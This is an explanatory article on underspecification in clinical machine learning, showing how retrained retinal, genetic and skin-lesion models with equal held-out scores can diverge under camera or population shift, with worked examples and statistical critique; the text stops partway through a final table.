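# Seed-dependent stress-test failures in medical imaging and health-record prediction models

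## Training a clinical model, and testing it by retraining

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a photograph of the retina or a series of blood tests, and estimates the risk that the patient has or will develop a disease. Many newer models are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the diagnoses of past patients. Training involves random choices, which the computer derives from a random seed, a number that the developer sets. Training again on the same data with a different seed produces different weights, and so a different model. The two models tend to score almost the same on the usual test, but they can behave differently on patients unlike those in the training data.

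*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020) describes models trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. Two of these models had the same design, code and training photographs, and differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. On the four camera types in the training data, both models' risk estimates matched the observed frequency of disease almost equally well. On a fifth type, absent from training, the same risk estimate corresponded to a different frequency of disease depending on which model produced it. The ordinary test, which uses the camera types seen in training, gives a hospital no basis for choosing which of the two to install.

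### From photographs to a frozen model

Developers rarely train an image model from scratch. They usually start with a network that has already been trained on a large collection of images for a different purpose, a stage called pretraining. The usual collection is ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs sorted by subject. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised alternative, RETFound, a network pretrained on about 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. The developer then adds a new final layer that outputs diagnoses and continues training the network on labelled medical images, a stage called fine-tuning.

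For example, in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) used 4,370 retinal photographs from Bangladesh, each with one of nine diagnoses. They split the photographs at random into 3,059 for training, 655 for validation and 656 for testing. They trained only the new final layer for the first three passes through the training photographs, then the whole network for up to 25 passes. They kept the weights that did best on the validation photographs and used the same photographs to set every threshold. They then calculated the final score on the 656 test photographs, which they had not used to train the model, choose the weights or set the thresholds.

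That last step is a held-out test, which uses cases set aside at random from the same source as the training data. It can detect a model that has only memorised its training cases, provided no patient has images in both the training and test sets. Verma and colleagues kept all of each patient's images in the same set, so a left eye could not be in the training set and the right eye in the test set. Sourav and colleagues could not do this because their photographs had no patient identifiers. In both studies, the test photographs come from the same clinics and cameras as the training photographs, so a good score is evidence about how the model performs on more patients of that kind.

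Once training ends, the weights are frozen, and the same photograph gives the same risk estimate every time. Chance enters earlier, during training, and affects which model results. Sourav and colleagues trained each of their networks three times, with the seeds 42, 1337 and 2025, and chose the frozen models from seed 42 to test on photographs from elsewhere.

The pipeline is the whole procedure that turns training data into a model and checks it on held-out cases. The trained model is one fixed set of weights from one run of that procedure. Testing the pipeline does not by itself test the model that a clinic installs. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis* that the performance of the trained algorithm matters for clinical use, while the stability of the training method does not.

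Chance enters a run in several places, which Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list:

- Starting weights. Any layer without preset values starts from random ones. In fine-tuning this usually means only the new final layer.
- The order of the data. Training works through the images in small, shuffled batches and adjusts the weights after each, so a different shuffle takes the weights along a different path.
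- Augmentation, the practice of flipping, rotating or recolouring training images at random to make the model less sensitive to such changes.
- Dropout and similar methods, which switch off a random part of the network at each step so that the model does not lean too heavily on any one part.
- Low-level operations on the graphics processor, which can give very slightly different results from one run to the next because the software trades exact repeatability for speed. No seed controls these. A developer can only switch the behaviour off, and the training then runs more slowly.

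It seems to matter little which of these sources of chance is varied. Summers and Dinneen trained a small network from scratch on everyday images. When they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the finished models varied nearly as much as when every source of chance was allowed to vary, because training magnifies small differences. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the model still depends on the seed, as Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*. A developer who always uses the same seed also never sees the models that other seeds would produce.

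### Ranking, calibration and the decision threshold

"Equal test scores" can mean several things, and the retinal case turns on the difference between them.

The most common score for a model that makes a yes-or-no diagnosis is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Suppose a model gives two diseased patients risks of 80% and 40%, and three healthy patients risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. The diseased patient has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

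This sum depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. Calibration is the agreement between the predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a hundred patients a risk of 20% each, about twenty of them should turn out to have the disease. If forty do, the model is badly calibrated at that level, however well it ranks them. To check calibration across the whole range, researchers group patients by predicted risk and plot the share who had the disease in each group. D'Amour and colleagues drew such plots for their two retinal models, separately for each camera.

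Calibration matters because doctors act when a patient's estimated risk reaches a decision threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is advanced surgery at 10% or above and conservative surgery below that. The 10% threshold reflects a judgment that it is acceptable for up to nine women to have more surgery than they need for each woman whose cancer gets the right operation. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100. The AUC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would have an estimate below the threshold.

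An error of that size would be obvious, but a smaller one is harder to see. If one model put a woman's risk at 12% and a retrained copy put it at 8%, she would get advanced surgery based on the first result but not the second. A decision flip is a change like this in a patient's yes-or-no result, whether it comes from a new seed or an altered input.

### What underspecification means

D'Amour and colleagues gave the general condition behind the retinal case the name underspecification, and their definition has a simple mathematical form. Write *f* for a trained model, *X* for a patient's data and *Y* for the true diagnosis, and let the loss *ℓ* be a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The model's predictive risk (a statistician's term, not to be confused with the risk of disease) is the average penalty over the population that supplied the training data:

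*R*(*f*) = E[ *ℓ*( *f*(*X*), *Y* ) ]

Training searches for a model with a low *R*, and the held-out test estimates the *R* of the model it finds. *F*\* is the set of models that the network's design allows and whose *R* is close to the lowest attainable. A pipeline is underspecified when *F*\* contains many different models that it could return. The data and the test don't determine which one it returns, so the choice depends on the seed or something else arbitrary. This is a problem only if the models in *F*\* behave differently somewhere the model will be used.

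"Close" has to allow for small differences in accuracy, because a held-out test set is itself a sample. With 1,000 test photographs, an accuracy of 90% is uncertain by nearly two percentage points either way, so models a few tenths of a point apart are practically equivalent.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as images from a new camera. The sign of underspecification is that some retrained models stay accurate under the shift and others, which had looked just as good, do not. If every retrained model lost the same ten points of accuracy on the new camera's images, the pipeline would have a serious problem, but switching to another of its models would not help. D'Amour and colleagues treat that sort of structural mismatch as a separate kind of failure.

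Later papers have used "underspecification" more loosely. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, a guide to quality assurance, applies it to models that do well on training data and poorly on real-world data, which would also cover the uniform failure. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, start from the original idea but measure it as variation in the overall score from seed to seed, which they add to the statistical uncertainty when comparing two methods. That correction is sensible for such comparisons, but the measure would miss the retinal case, where the overall scores hardly varied.

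### The retraining protocol

Since nobody can list the members of *F*\*, D'Amour and colleagues sampled some. They built a retrained set by running one pipeline several times on the same data, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the seed. They then confirmed that the models in the set scored nearly the same on the held-out test, and ran stress tests on each one to check behaviour that the overall held-out score does not measure.

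D'Amour and Heller (2021) make clear in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that the medical pipelines they studied were research pipelines. The team deliberately checked them only on randomly held-out data. A company seeking approval for a device would have to do more.

Medical studies tend to retrain a model only a few times because training takes a lot of computing time. Bosma and colleagues worked with ensembles, which average the predictions of several trained models. Training one of their five-model ensembles took about 180 hours on a graphics processor. Limited to about 4,000 hours, they retrained each ensemble seven or ten times.

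There is no general agreement on what counts as a stress test, but D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A stratified test scores the model separately within subgroups, such as skin types. It can reuse the held-out cases if their subgroups were recorded. A shifted test uses data from a different source. For example, *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) chose all settings of a retinal classifier on photographs from one make of camera, then tested it without further fitting on unseen photographs from that make and another. Without the same-camera score, errors caused by a hard diagnosis could be mistaken for errors caused by the change of camera. A contrastive test alters one input and compares the two outputs. For example, one could change the hour at which a patient's blood tests were ordered, leave the results alone, and see whether the predicted risk changes. This doesn't require knowing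 the true diagnosis, but it does require confidence that the change should make no difference.

With the stress-test scores in hand, D'Amour and colleagues ask three things about the spread across the retrained set.

To judge whether the spread in stress-test scores across retrained models is large, researchers compare it with the spread on the held-out test. They often express each model's distance from the average across models in units of the held-out standard deviation. If the held-out scores are nearly identical, this unit is tiny, and a difference of no clinical interest can look enormous. Scores also vary more on small subgroups simply because there are fewer patients. Two models that disagree on one patient in ten, with neither better overall, will typically differ in accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 patients and by about two points on 200. The fair comparison for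 a subgroup of 200 is therefore with random samples of 200 held-out cases.

If the models with slightly better held-out scores also did better on the new camera, a developer could simply keep the one with the best held-out score. To check this, the developer can correlate the two scores across the retrained models. With ten models the check is insensitive, because a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

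Models can differ because each makes its own scattered errors, or because training has given them different rules. For example, one may rely on a feature of the photograph that another ignores. Only this second, systematic kind of difference should persist in a new batch of photographs from the same camera. D'Amour and colleagues' evidence for a systematic difference was the calibration plots of the two retinal models, whose curves diverged in overall shape on the fifth camera.

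The spread the protocol finds is a lower bound on the full range of behaviour within *F*\*, because the protocol changes only the seed. A developer could equally well have chosen another learning rate, image size or network design and got the same held-out score, but changing seeds produces none of those models. In the retinal experiment, the pretrained weights also stayed the same, because the seed varied only in fine-tuning.

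The gap is widest for pipelines that keep the pretrained network fixed and train only a final linear layer, one of the methods that Verma and colleagues compare. The training error of such a layer has a single minimum, which a well-run procedure approaches from any starting point, so new seeds should give almost the same model. But the choice of pretrained network would remain as arbitrary as before. A wide spread across seeds is therefore good evidence that a pipeline is underspecified, once sampling noise is ruled out, but a narrow spread may only mean that changing the seed could change little in the model.

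## Why the training data leave several models equally good

A model with two inputs and no neural network can already be underspecified. Imagine a retinal model in which *x*₁ measures a real sign of disease, such as bleeding, and *x*₂ measures contrast in the photograph, which depends on the camera as well as the eye. On every camera in the training data, *x*₁ and *x*₂ happen to be equal. The developer fits the score

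*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

to a grade of disease that equals *x*₁. Since the inputs are equal, the score is just (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁, and any two weights that add up to 1 give every patient the correct score. A held-out test on the same cameras gives all of these models full marks.

Suppose one training run ends with the weights (0.9, 0.1) and another with (0.3, 0.7), and the clinic refers patients who score 0.8 or more. A patient with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 scores 1 on both models. Then the clinic buys a camera that halves the contrast, so *x*₂ falls to 0.5. The first model now gives 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 and the second gives 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the clinic refers the patient only if it uses the first model. For any weights that sum to 1, the score on the new camera is (1 + *w*₁)/2, so every model with *w*₁ below 0.6 misses this patient.

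The seed can decide which of these models the developer gets. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. Here the inputs are equal, so both weights receive the same adjustment and the gap between them never changes. A run that starts at (0.4, −0.4) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and a run that starts at (−0.2, 0.2) ends at (0.3, 0.7). Both runs start by giving every patient a score of zero, and if they process the data in the same order, they give the same score to each training photograph at every step. The developer could not tell the two models apart by testing them on photographs from those cameras, however many photographs the developer collected.

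Many developers add a small penalty on large weights, which makes the solution unique. In this example, every run then arrives at (0.5, 0.5), whatever the seed, and the patient scores 0.75 on the new camera. But the solution depends on the choice of units, a convention that has nothing to do with disease. If the software recorded contrast in numbers twice as large, the same penalty would lead every run to a model equivalent to (0.2, 0.8), and the patient would score 0.6.

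Two real measurements are never exactly equal, but models that weight them differently can still perform almost equally well. Suppose *x*₂ differs from *x*₁ by about 0.05 at random, and the recorded grade varies by about 0.3 for reasons that no model could predict. The typical error is then 0.300 with the weights (0.9, 0.1) and 0.302 with (0.3, 0.7), a difference that only a very large test set could reveal. Correctly graded photographs from the low-contrast camera would distinguish the models much faster, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both kinds of camera. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) makes the general point that performance on data from the training source cannot identify the model that will work elsewhere unless the developer adds assumptions or data from more varied sources.

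### A thousand genetic scores for eye pressure

Polygenic scores, used in medical genetics, are a real example of models with nearly interchangeable inputs. Each score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many DNA variants, where each contribution is a weight multiplied by the number of copies of the variant a person carries. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, and a variant with no effect on the trait can predict it almost as well as a neighbour that does affect it. Developers commonly group correlated variants into clusters and use a rule of thumb to choose one to keep from each.

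In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues used genetic data to predict the pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma. The data came from UK Biobank, a large research collection of genetic and health data from volunteers in Britain. They sorted 4,054 genetic variants into 129 clusters, averaging about 31 variants each, and drew 1,000 sets containing one variant from every cluster. For each set, they fitted a linear score on British participants. These 1,000 sets are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Even with only two variants per cluster, there would be 2¹²⁹ possible sets, or about 7 × 10³⁸.

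The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance diverged on participants whom the paper calls "non-British". Correlations between variants depend on a population's ancestry, so a variant that is a good proxy for its active neighbour in one group can be a poor proxy in another. Such a variant corresponds to the contrast *x*₂, and the change of population corresponds to the new camera.

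The rank correlation between performance on British and on "non-British" participants was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 no relation. A score's rank in the British group therefore accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in its rank in the other. Some of this weakness is expected, because the order of a thousand nearly tied scores is largely noise. Either way, the held-out ranking gives a developer almost no help in choosing a score.

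D'Amour and colleagues varied the choice of features here, not the random seed. With the variants fixed, a new seed would have given practically the same linear score. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that *F*\*, the set of near-optimal models, can contain models that transfer very differently, even when they are simple and linear, but it doesn't show how much of that set changing the seed would reach.

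Teney and colleagues note that training neural networks from different starting weights does not always produce very different models, so they forced the models to differ. They trained several image models at once, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same small changes in the input. In the two-input example, this penalty could lead to the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one model uses only the disease signal and the other uses only contrast. They added a second penalty to keep each model sensitive to changes that occur in natural images, because otherwise the models could satisfy the first penalty by differing only on unrealistic images. On a task that involved answering questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

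### A small shift that harms only one of two models

D'Amour and colleagues also showed mathematically that chance alone can produce models with equal error and different weak points. They analysed a simplified neural network known as a random-feature model:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁ σ(*v*₁ · *x*) + *a*₂ σ(*v*₂ · *x*) + … + *a*ₙ σ(*v*ₙ · *x*)

Each *v* is a list of random numbers that the computer draws once and never adjusts. The model multiplies the inputs by those numbers and adds up the results (the dot), then applies a fixed curve, σ, to each total. Training sets only the weights *a*, so the random draw of the *v*'s corresponds to the choice of seed.

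Two models trained on the same data with independent draws of the *v*'s have practically the same ordinary error when the numbers of inputs, features and training cases are all large, because the effects of the random draws average out. But the specific errors each model makes depend on its own *v*'s. Someone who knows one model's *v*'s can calculate a small shift in the direction where that model is most vulnerable. Adding this shift to every test input raises that model's error about threefold. The other model's error stays about the same, because the weak directions of two independent models have almost nothing in common in a space with very many dimensions.

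This shift is adversarial, meaning that it is designed to harm one particular model. A change such as a new camera isn't designed to harm a model, and a small displacement in a random direction would usually have little effect on either model. The result rules out any general guarantee that two models with equal held-out error will still have equal error under small shifts. It doesn't establish how often hospitals encounter shifts that separate such models, which has to be measured empirically.

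### When the training data favour the wrong model

In the two-input example, one of the equally good models, (1, 0), works on any camera, so the only problem is that training may not return it. D'Amour and Heller contrast this with a structural mismatch between the training problem and the real one, where the model that best fits the training data is the wrong one to use.

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so photographs of melanomas may show ink more often than photographs of harmless moles do. Suppose that half of the lesions that look ambiguous are melanomas, and that ink surrounds 90% of these melanomas but only 10% of the ambiguous harmless moles. On ambiguous lesions, a model that uses only the lesion can be right only half the time, while a model that uses the ink is right 90% of the time. Held-out photographs from the same clinics have the same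 pattern of ink, so the model that uses it is more accurate on them too. Any well-run training procedure will therefore produce a model that relies on ink, whatever the seed.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of how ink affects a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained the network on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, before and after marking the skin with violet ink. They also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

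| Photographs | Harmless moles called melanoma (of 107) | Melanomas found (of 23) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

These were the same moles, so the change in the photographs caused the 41 extra false alarms. The ink mainly harmed classification at the decision threshold. The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose, because ink raised the risk estimates of both moles and melanomas and left most of their order intact. Cropping also gave fewer false alarms than the original unmarked photographs, which suggests that something else around the lesion, or its size in the frame, had also mattered.

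The researchers suspected that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, which would explain the network's behaviour. But they tested only one trained model. If they had trained it ten times and all ten versions had flagged inked moles as melanoma, a structural cause would be the natural explanation. If four had done so and six had ignored the ink, with equal held-out scores, the pipeline would be underspecified. To fix a structural fault, the developer would have to change the training data, the inputs or the training objective.

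### Redundant cues, useful cues and rare ones

The type of failure a misleading cue leads to depends on whether the cue adds information that the rest of the image lacks. In the two-input example, contrast added nothing because the disease signal already contained the same information. In the invented ink example, ink raised accuracy on the ambiguous lesions by 40 percentage points.

Much of the evidence on skin models doesn't separate these possibilities. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a method for labelling what individual units in a network respond to. In a skin-lesion network, the method found a unit that responds to measurement scale bars, which the network used somewhat more for melanoma than for other diagnoses. This shows that one model used the cue, but another training run might have produced an equally good model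 that didn't. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairness in skin diagnosis, recounts an earlier finding by Bissoto and colleagues that skin classifiers stayed accurate even with the lesion removed from the image. The surroundings evidently contain information about the diagnosis. A model could ignore them without losing accuracy if the lesion contains the same information; otherwise, the best model for those images has to use them.

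One reason the training data can leave several models equally good is that a cue can be useful but rare. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) searched all 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection of skin images, for features unrelated to disease. They found ink in 621 images, rulers in 3,445 and dark corners or borders in 9,187. They did not break these counts down by diagnosis, so the counts alone don't show whether ink would help a model find melanomas in this collection.

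Suppose ignoring ink doubled a model's error rate on inked images from 10% to 20%. Inked images are about 2.5% of the collection, so overall accuracy would fall by a quarter of a percentage point. A held-out test of 2,500 images would probably not detect a difference that small. Although the best model for this collection would use ink, models that use it and models that ignore it would look equally good in practice, and the seed could determine which kind training produces.

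The other reason is that models can share a defect but have it to different degrees. Katsch and colleagues (2022) compared three network designs on skin images onto which they had superimposed artefacts such as rulers and ink. When every test image had artefacts, the three designs lost 0.030, 0.045 and 0.011 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well they found diseased cases without raising false alarms. The researchers then deliberately caused a structural failure by adding artefacts to the training images of only one diagnosis, and performance fell. The comparison varied the network design, not the seed, and the differences became statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test images had artefacts. Still, all three designs shared the weakness, and its size varied fourfold depending on which design the developer chose.

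### Taking a cue away

In a structural failure, making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary cases. In the invented example, ignoring the ink would lower the model's accuracy on ambiguous lesions in the held-out test from 90% to 50%, though the model would then be safer for a clinic that marks every mole before photographing it.

Removing a suspect input from an underspecified pipeline need not lower held-out performance. If the developer deletes contrast from the two-input model, training puts all the weight on the disease signal, and the held-out score stays perfect. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues found that a health-record model of kidney injury kept its held-out performance when they removed the timestamp. If a model retrained without a suspect input keeps its held-out score, the remaining inputs offered another way to reach that score.

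The replacement may not be better, though. If the photographs had a third property that also tracked the disease on the old cameras, such as overall brightness, a model that couldn't use contrast could rely on brightness and fail on the next camera instead, so the new model needs its own stress test. Removal is also much easier for a column in a table than for a property of an image. A developer can delete a timestamp or crop out a ruler, but a camera's effect on contrast is spread over every pixel.

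When an input can't be deleted, a developer can sometimes restrict how the model uses it. A shape constraint, for example, can prevent a model from predicting better survival as a cancer's stage gets worse, all else equal. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) similarly applies clinicians' knowledge to prostate cancer models and examines the effect at different degrees of underspecification. The less the training data constrain a model, the more room there is to impose such a rule without losing held-out accuracy. But clinicians have to know which behaviour to ask for, and few could write a rule for how a network should respond to the contrast of a retinal camera.

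## Retinal models and an unseen camera

Diabetes weakens the small blood vessels of the retina. In a photograph of the back of the eye, the damage appears as tiny red dots, larger bleeds and yellowish deposits called hard exudates. Graders sort the photographs into five levels, from no retinopathy to the proliferative stage, in which fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. Early treatment can save sight, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those at the moderate level or worse to a specialist. Where specialists are scarce, a model can do the first reading.

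The signs of diabetic retinopathy are small, so differences between cameras can affect how well a model detects them. In *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) point to sharpness and colour. A model needs sharp edges to tell hard exudates from drusen, another kind of pale deposit, and sharpness depends on the camera's pixels and image processing. A shift in colour balance can make a speck of dust look like a small bleed. They trained a model on photographs from a single brand of camera in EyePACS, a large public collection, and measured its agreement with human graders using weighted kappa. This score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.877 on the training brand and between 0.737 and 0.811 on four others.

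Screening programmes can rarely standardise their cameras. *From Canon to Nikon* uses photographs from three clinics in São Paulo, about 65% of them taken with a Canon camera and the rest with a Nikon. A refurbished Canon of that model was listed at about 95,000 reais and the Nikon at about 35,000. A developer can collect training photographs from many hospitals, which is expensive, or restrict the software to one camera model, which excludes clinics that can't afford it.

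The survey *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) notes that high accuracy in early studies sometimes reflected camera brand, lighting or field of view instead of disease. A model could learn to use camera brand as a cue for disease if, for example, the hospital with the sickest patients used a different brand from the others.

### Ten models and a fifth camera

For the retinal experiment in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues took Inception-V4, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on photographs from EyePACS in the United States and from eye hospitals in India. They produced ten models this way, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The team tested all ten models on a standard set of 3,712 photographs and on 287 photographs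 from a fifth type of camera.

The ten AUCs varied more on the fifth camera type than on the standard test, and more than on most, but not all, of the four familiar types taken separately.

With only 287 photographs, some of that spread could be luck. The team therefore estimated the uncertainty of each spread with the jackknife, a method that recalculates a statistic many times, leaving out one observation each time. The paper doesn't specify what was left out, but photographs are the natural choice because the concern was the number of photographs. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the ten AUCs on *n* photographs, and let *s*₍₋ᵢ₎ be the same quantity without photograph *i*. If *s̄* is the average of these *n* values, the standard error is given by

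SE² = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Σ (*s*₍₋ᵢ₎ − *s̄*)²

If *s* barely changes whichever photograph is missing, the standard error is small. The test then divides the difference between the two spreads by their combined uncertainty:

*z* = (*s*_new − *s*_standard) / √(SE²_new + SE²_standard)

D'Amour and colleagues obtained *z* = 2.47, with a one-sided p-value of 0.007.

That p-value probably overstates the evidence. The standard error accounts for random error in *s* in either direction, but not for the upward bias from a small test set. For ten equally good models that make scattered errors, the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs. It would therefore be about √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times as large on 287 photographs as on 3,712, even if the new camera had no effect.

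The effect on *z* can be estimated. For ten such models, *s* averages about 2.9 times its own jackknife standard error, whatever the size of the test set. Taking the standard error on the new camera as the unit, the expected result is

*z* ≈ (2.9 − 2.9/3.6) / √(1 + 1/3.6²) ≈ 2.0

The observed 2.47 is only slightly higher. A better check would compare the new camera's results with those from random sets of 287 standard photographs that have the same proportion of diseased eyes. The comparison with the separate familiar cameras helps a little, because those test sets are smaller than the full 3,712. The AUC result alone is suggestive.

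### Calibration and referrals

D'Amour and colleagues' calibration plots for two of the ten models are better evidence that the models had learned different rules, because the two curves differ only on the fifth camera type.

This could change which patients are referred. Suppose a clinic refers anyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more, and 30 of 100 patients with similar signs have the disease. On the old cameras, both models give these patients a risk of about 30%, so the clinic refers them all. On the new camera, one model still gives 30% and the other gives 15%. With the second model, the clinic refers none of the 100 and misses all 30 cases. The second model's AUC could still be as good as the first's if it lowered every patient's estimated risk in the same way. The clinic could correct the estimates using diagnosed cases photographed on the new camera, but each model would need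 its own correction.

Sourav and colleagues measured a failure of this kind in glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Their system, an average of several networks, cleared 92.7% of healthy eyes in the held-out test. They then applied the same decision rule to 800 photographs from outside the training source, 720 of which showed healthy eyes. The system cleared only 41.1% of the healthy eyes, raising about 424 false alarms instead of the 53 expected from the held-out rate. It still found 95% of the glaucoma cases, and its AUC was 0.885, so it kept much of its ability to rank patients. This result comes from one trained system, but the other systems in the study also raised far too many false alarms on these photographs, so a new seed would probably not have fixed the problem.

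The retinal plots compare two of the ten models, and a pair chosen for display may differ more than most of the 45 possible pairs. The sample is also small, with 287 photographs. If these were divided equally among ten risk groups, each group would have about 29, and an observed disease frequency of 30% would be uncertain by 17 percentage points either way. However, both models were tested on the same photographs, so an unusual batch of patients would tend to affect both curves and would explain less of the gap between them.

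A hospital can't use this experiment to estimate how often this pipeline would produce an unsafe model. D'Amour and colleagues did not set a minimum standard for clinical use and count the models that fell below it. Even if they had, ten models would be too few for a useful estimate. If all ten had passed, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The experiment also included only one new camera type, which may have been unusually easy or hard.

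### Repeating the test on public photographs

Mínguez Monedero, Westhaeusser and colleagues (2024), in *RADR*, ran a similar experiment but aimed to make models more robust. They used 62,467 EyePACS photographs and the camera labels that Yang and colleagues had worked out for that collection. They trained models to assign the five grades, with five seeds for each training method, and tested them on five cameras, labelled A to E. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of weighted kappa across the five seeds, multiplied by 100.

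| Test camera | Trained on A only | Trained on A, B and C | Trained on A, B and C, with a penalty for camera cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.3 ± 0.9 | 77.4 ± 1.8 | 78.1 ± 1.8 |
| B | 80.4 ± 0.1 | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 84.4 ± 0.6 |
| C | 64.6 ± 2.3 | 77.8 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 1.0 |
| D | 49.2 ± 4.3 | 58.9 ± 6.2 | 67.0 ± 4.2 |
| E | 72.4 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 4.2 | 72.6 ± 1.6 |

Ordinary training on cameras A, B and C is the closest match to the 2020 experiment. The standard deviation was 1.1 to 2.6 points on the three training cameras, and 6.2 and 4.2 points on the two unseen cameras. With a standard deviation of 6.2, the best and worst of five models would typically be about 14 points apart. A developer who trained only one model would not know where in that range it fell.

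The average on camera D was also about 20 points below the average on the training cameras. Most of this drop was therefore common to the five models, though its size varied with the seed. A new camera can cause both a shared drop and differences between seeds, and choosing a better seed would address only the second, smaller problem.

With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one, so the ranges for seen and unseen cameras overlap. If the unseen cameras also had fewer test photographs, sampling noise would explain part of the difference. There are also exceptions to the pattern. The models trained only on camera A varied less on camera B, which they had never seen, than on camera A. When Mínguez Monedero and colleagues randomly altered the colours of the training photographs from cameras A, B and C, the models varied by 6.3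 points on camera C but only 1.0 on the unseen camera E.

The penalty for camera cues comes from domain-adversarial training. A second part of the network is trained to identify the camera from the features that the main part extracts, while the main part is trained to prevent this. Compared with ordinary training on the same cameras, the method raised the average on camera D by about 8 points and reduced the spread on both unseen cameras. This result would be expected if the data allowed several solutions and the penalty excluded some that depend on the camera.

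A follow-up study, *AdvBlur* (Kanagalingam, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2025), used a different constraint. It added copies of the training photographs blurred so heavily that only the background remained, and trained the model to give all five grades equal probability on these copies so that it would learn not to diagnose from background colour and lighting. The model's accuracy was 81.8% on camera D and 83.3% on camera E, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ordinary training in the 2024 study gave 67.8% and 82.5%, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.8 points.

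The two studies prepared their photographs differently, so their results are only loosely comparable. Kanagalingam and colleagues don't state how many runs lie behind the camera figures, and they give no spread for cameras A to C, so their results don't show whether the spread grew on the new cameras. For three outside collections, they report using five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 points or less, compared with 1.3 to 2.9 for the 2024 method. The older method was still more accurate on average on one of the three collections.

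The seed can also change the conclusion of a study that compares methods. Sourav and colleagues tested whether adding a network that processed only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, improved their system. On held-out photographs, the added network made almost no difference with any of the three seeds. On one outside collection, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 12.5, depending on the seed. The largest gain came from seed 42, which they had chosen for the main outside tests. With another seed, they might have reported that the network did not help on that collection. On two other outside collections, the gain was similar for all three seeds, at 1.9 to 2.7 points on one and 5.8 to 7.4 on the other.

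### Foundation models and choices other than the seed

Many recent retinal models are built on a foundation model, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images and meant for many tasks. *From Canon to Nikon* tested one called RETFound-Green, which was pretrained on 75,000 retinal photographs. The study kept the network fixed and fitted simple classifiers to its output, using only Canon photographs. It compared five types of classifier and four image sizes, which shows how arbitrary choices other than the seed can affect results, but it did not vary the seed itself.

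The choice of classifier hardly mattered for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The best classifier on Canon photographs had an AUC of 0.940 on those photographs and 0.946 on Nikon photographs. Most of the alternatives also did about as well on one camera as on the other. For grading severity, classifiers that scored nearly the same on Canon photographs scored differently on Nikon photographs. The table gives weighted kappa with 95% confidence intervals.

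| Classifier and image size | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, 392 pixels | 0.692 (0.615–0.765) | 0.527 (0.478–0.577) |
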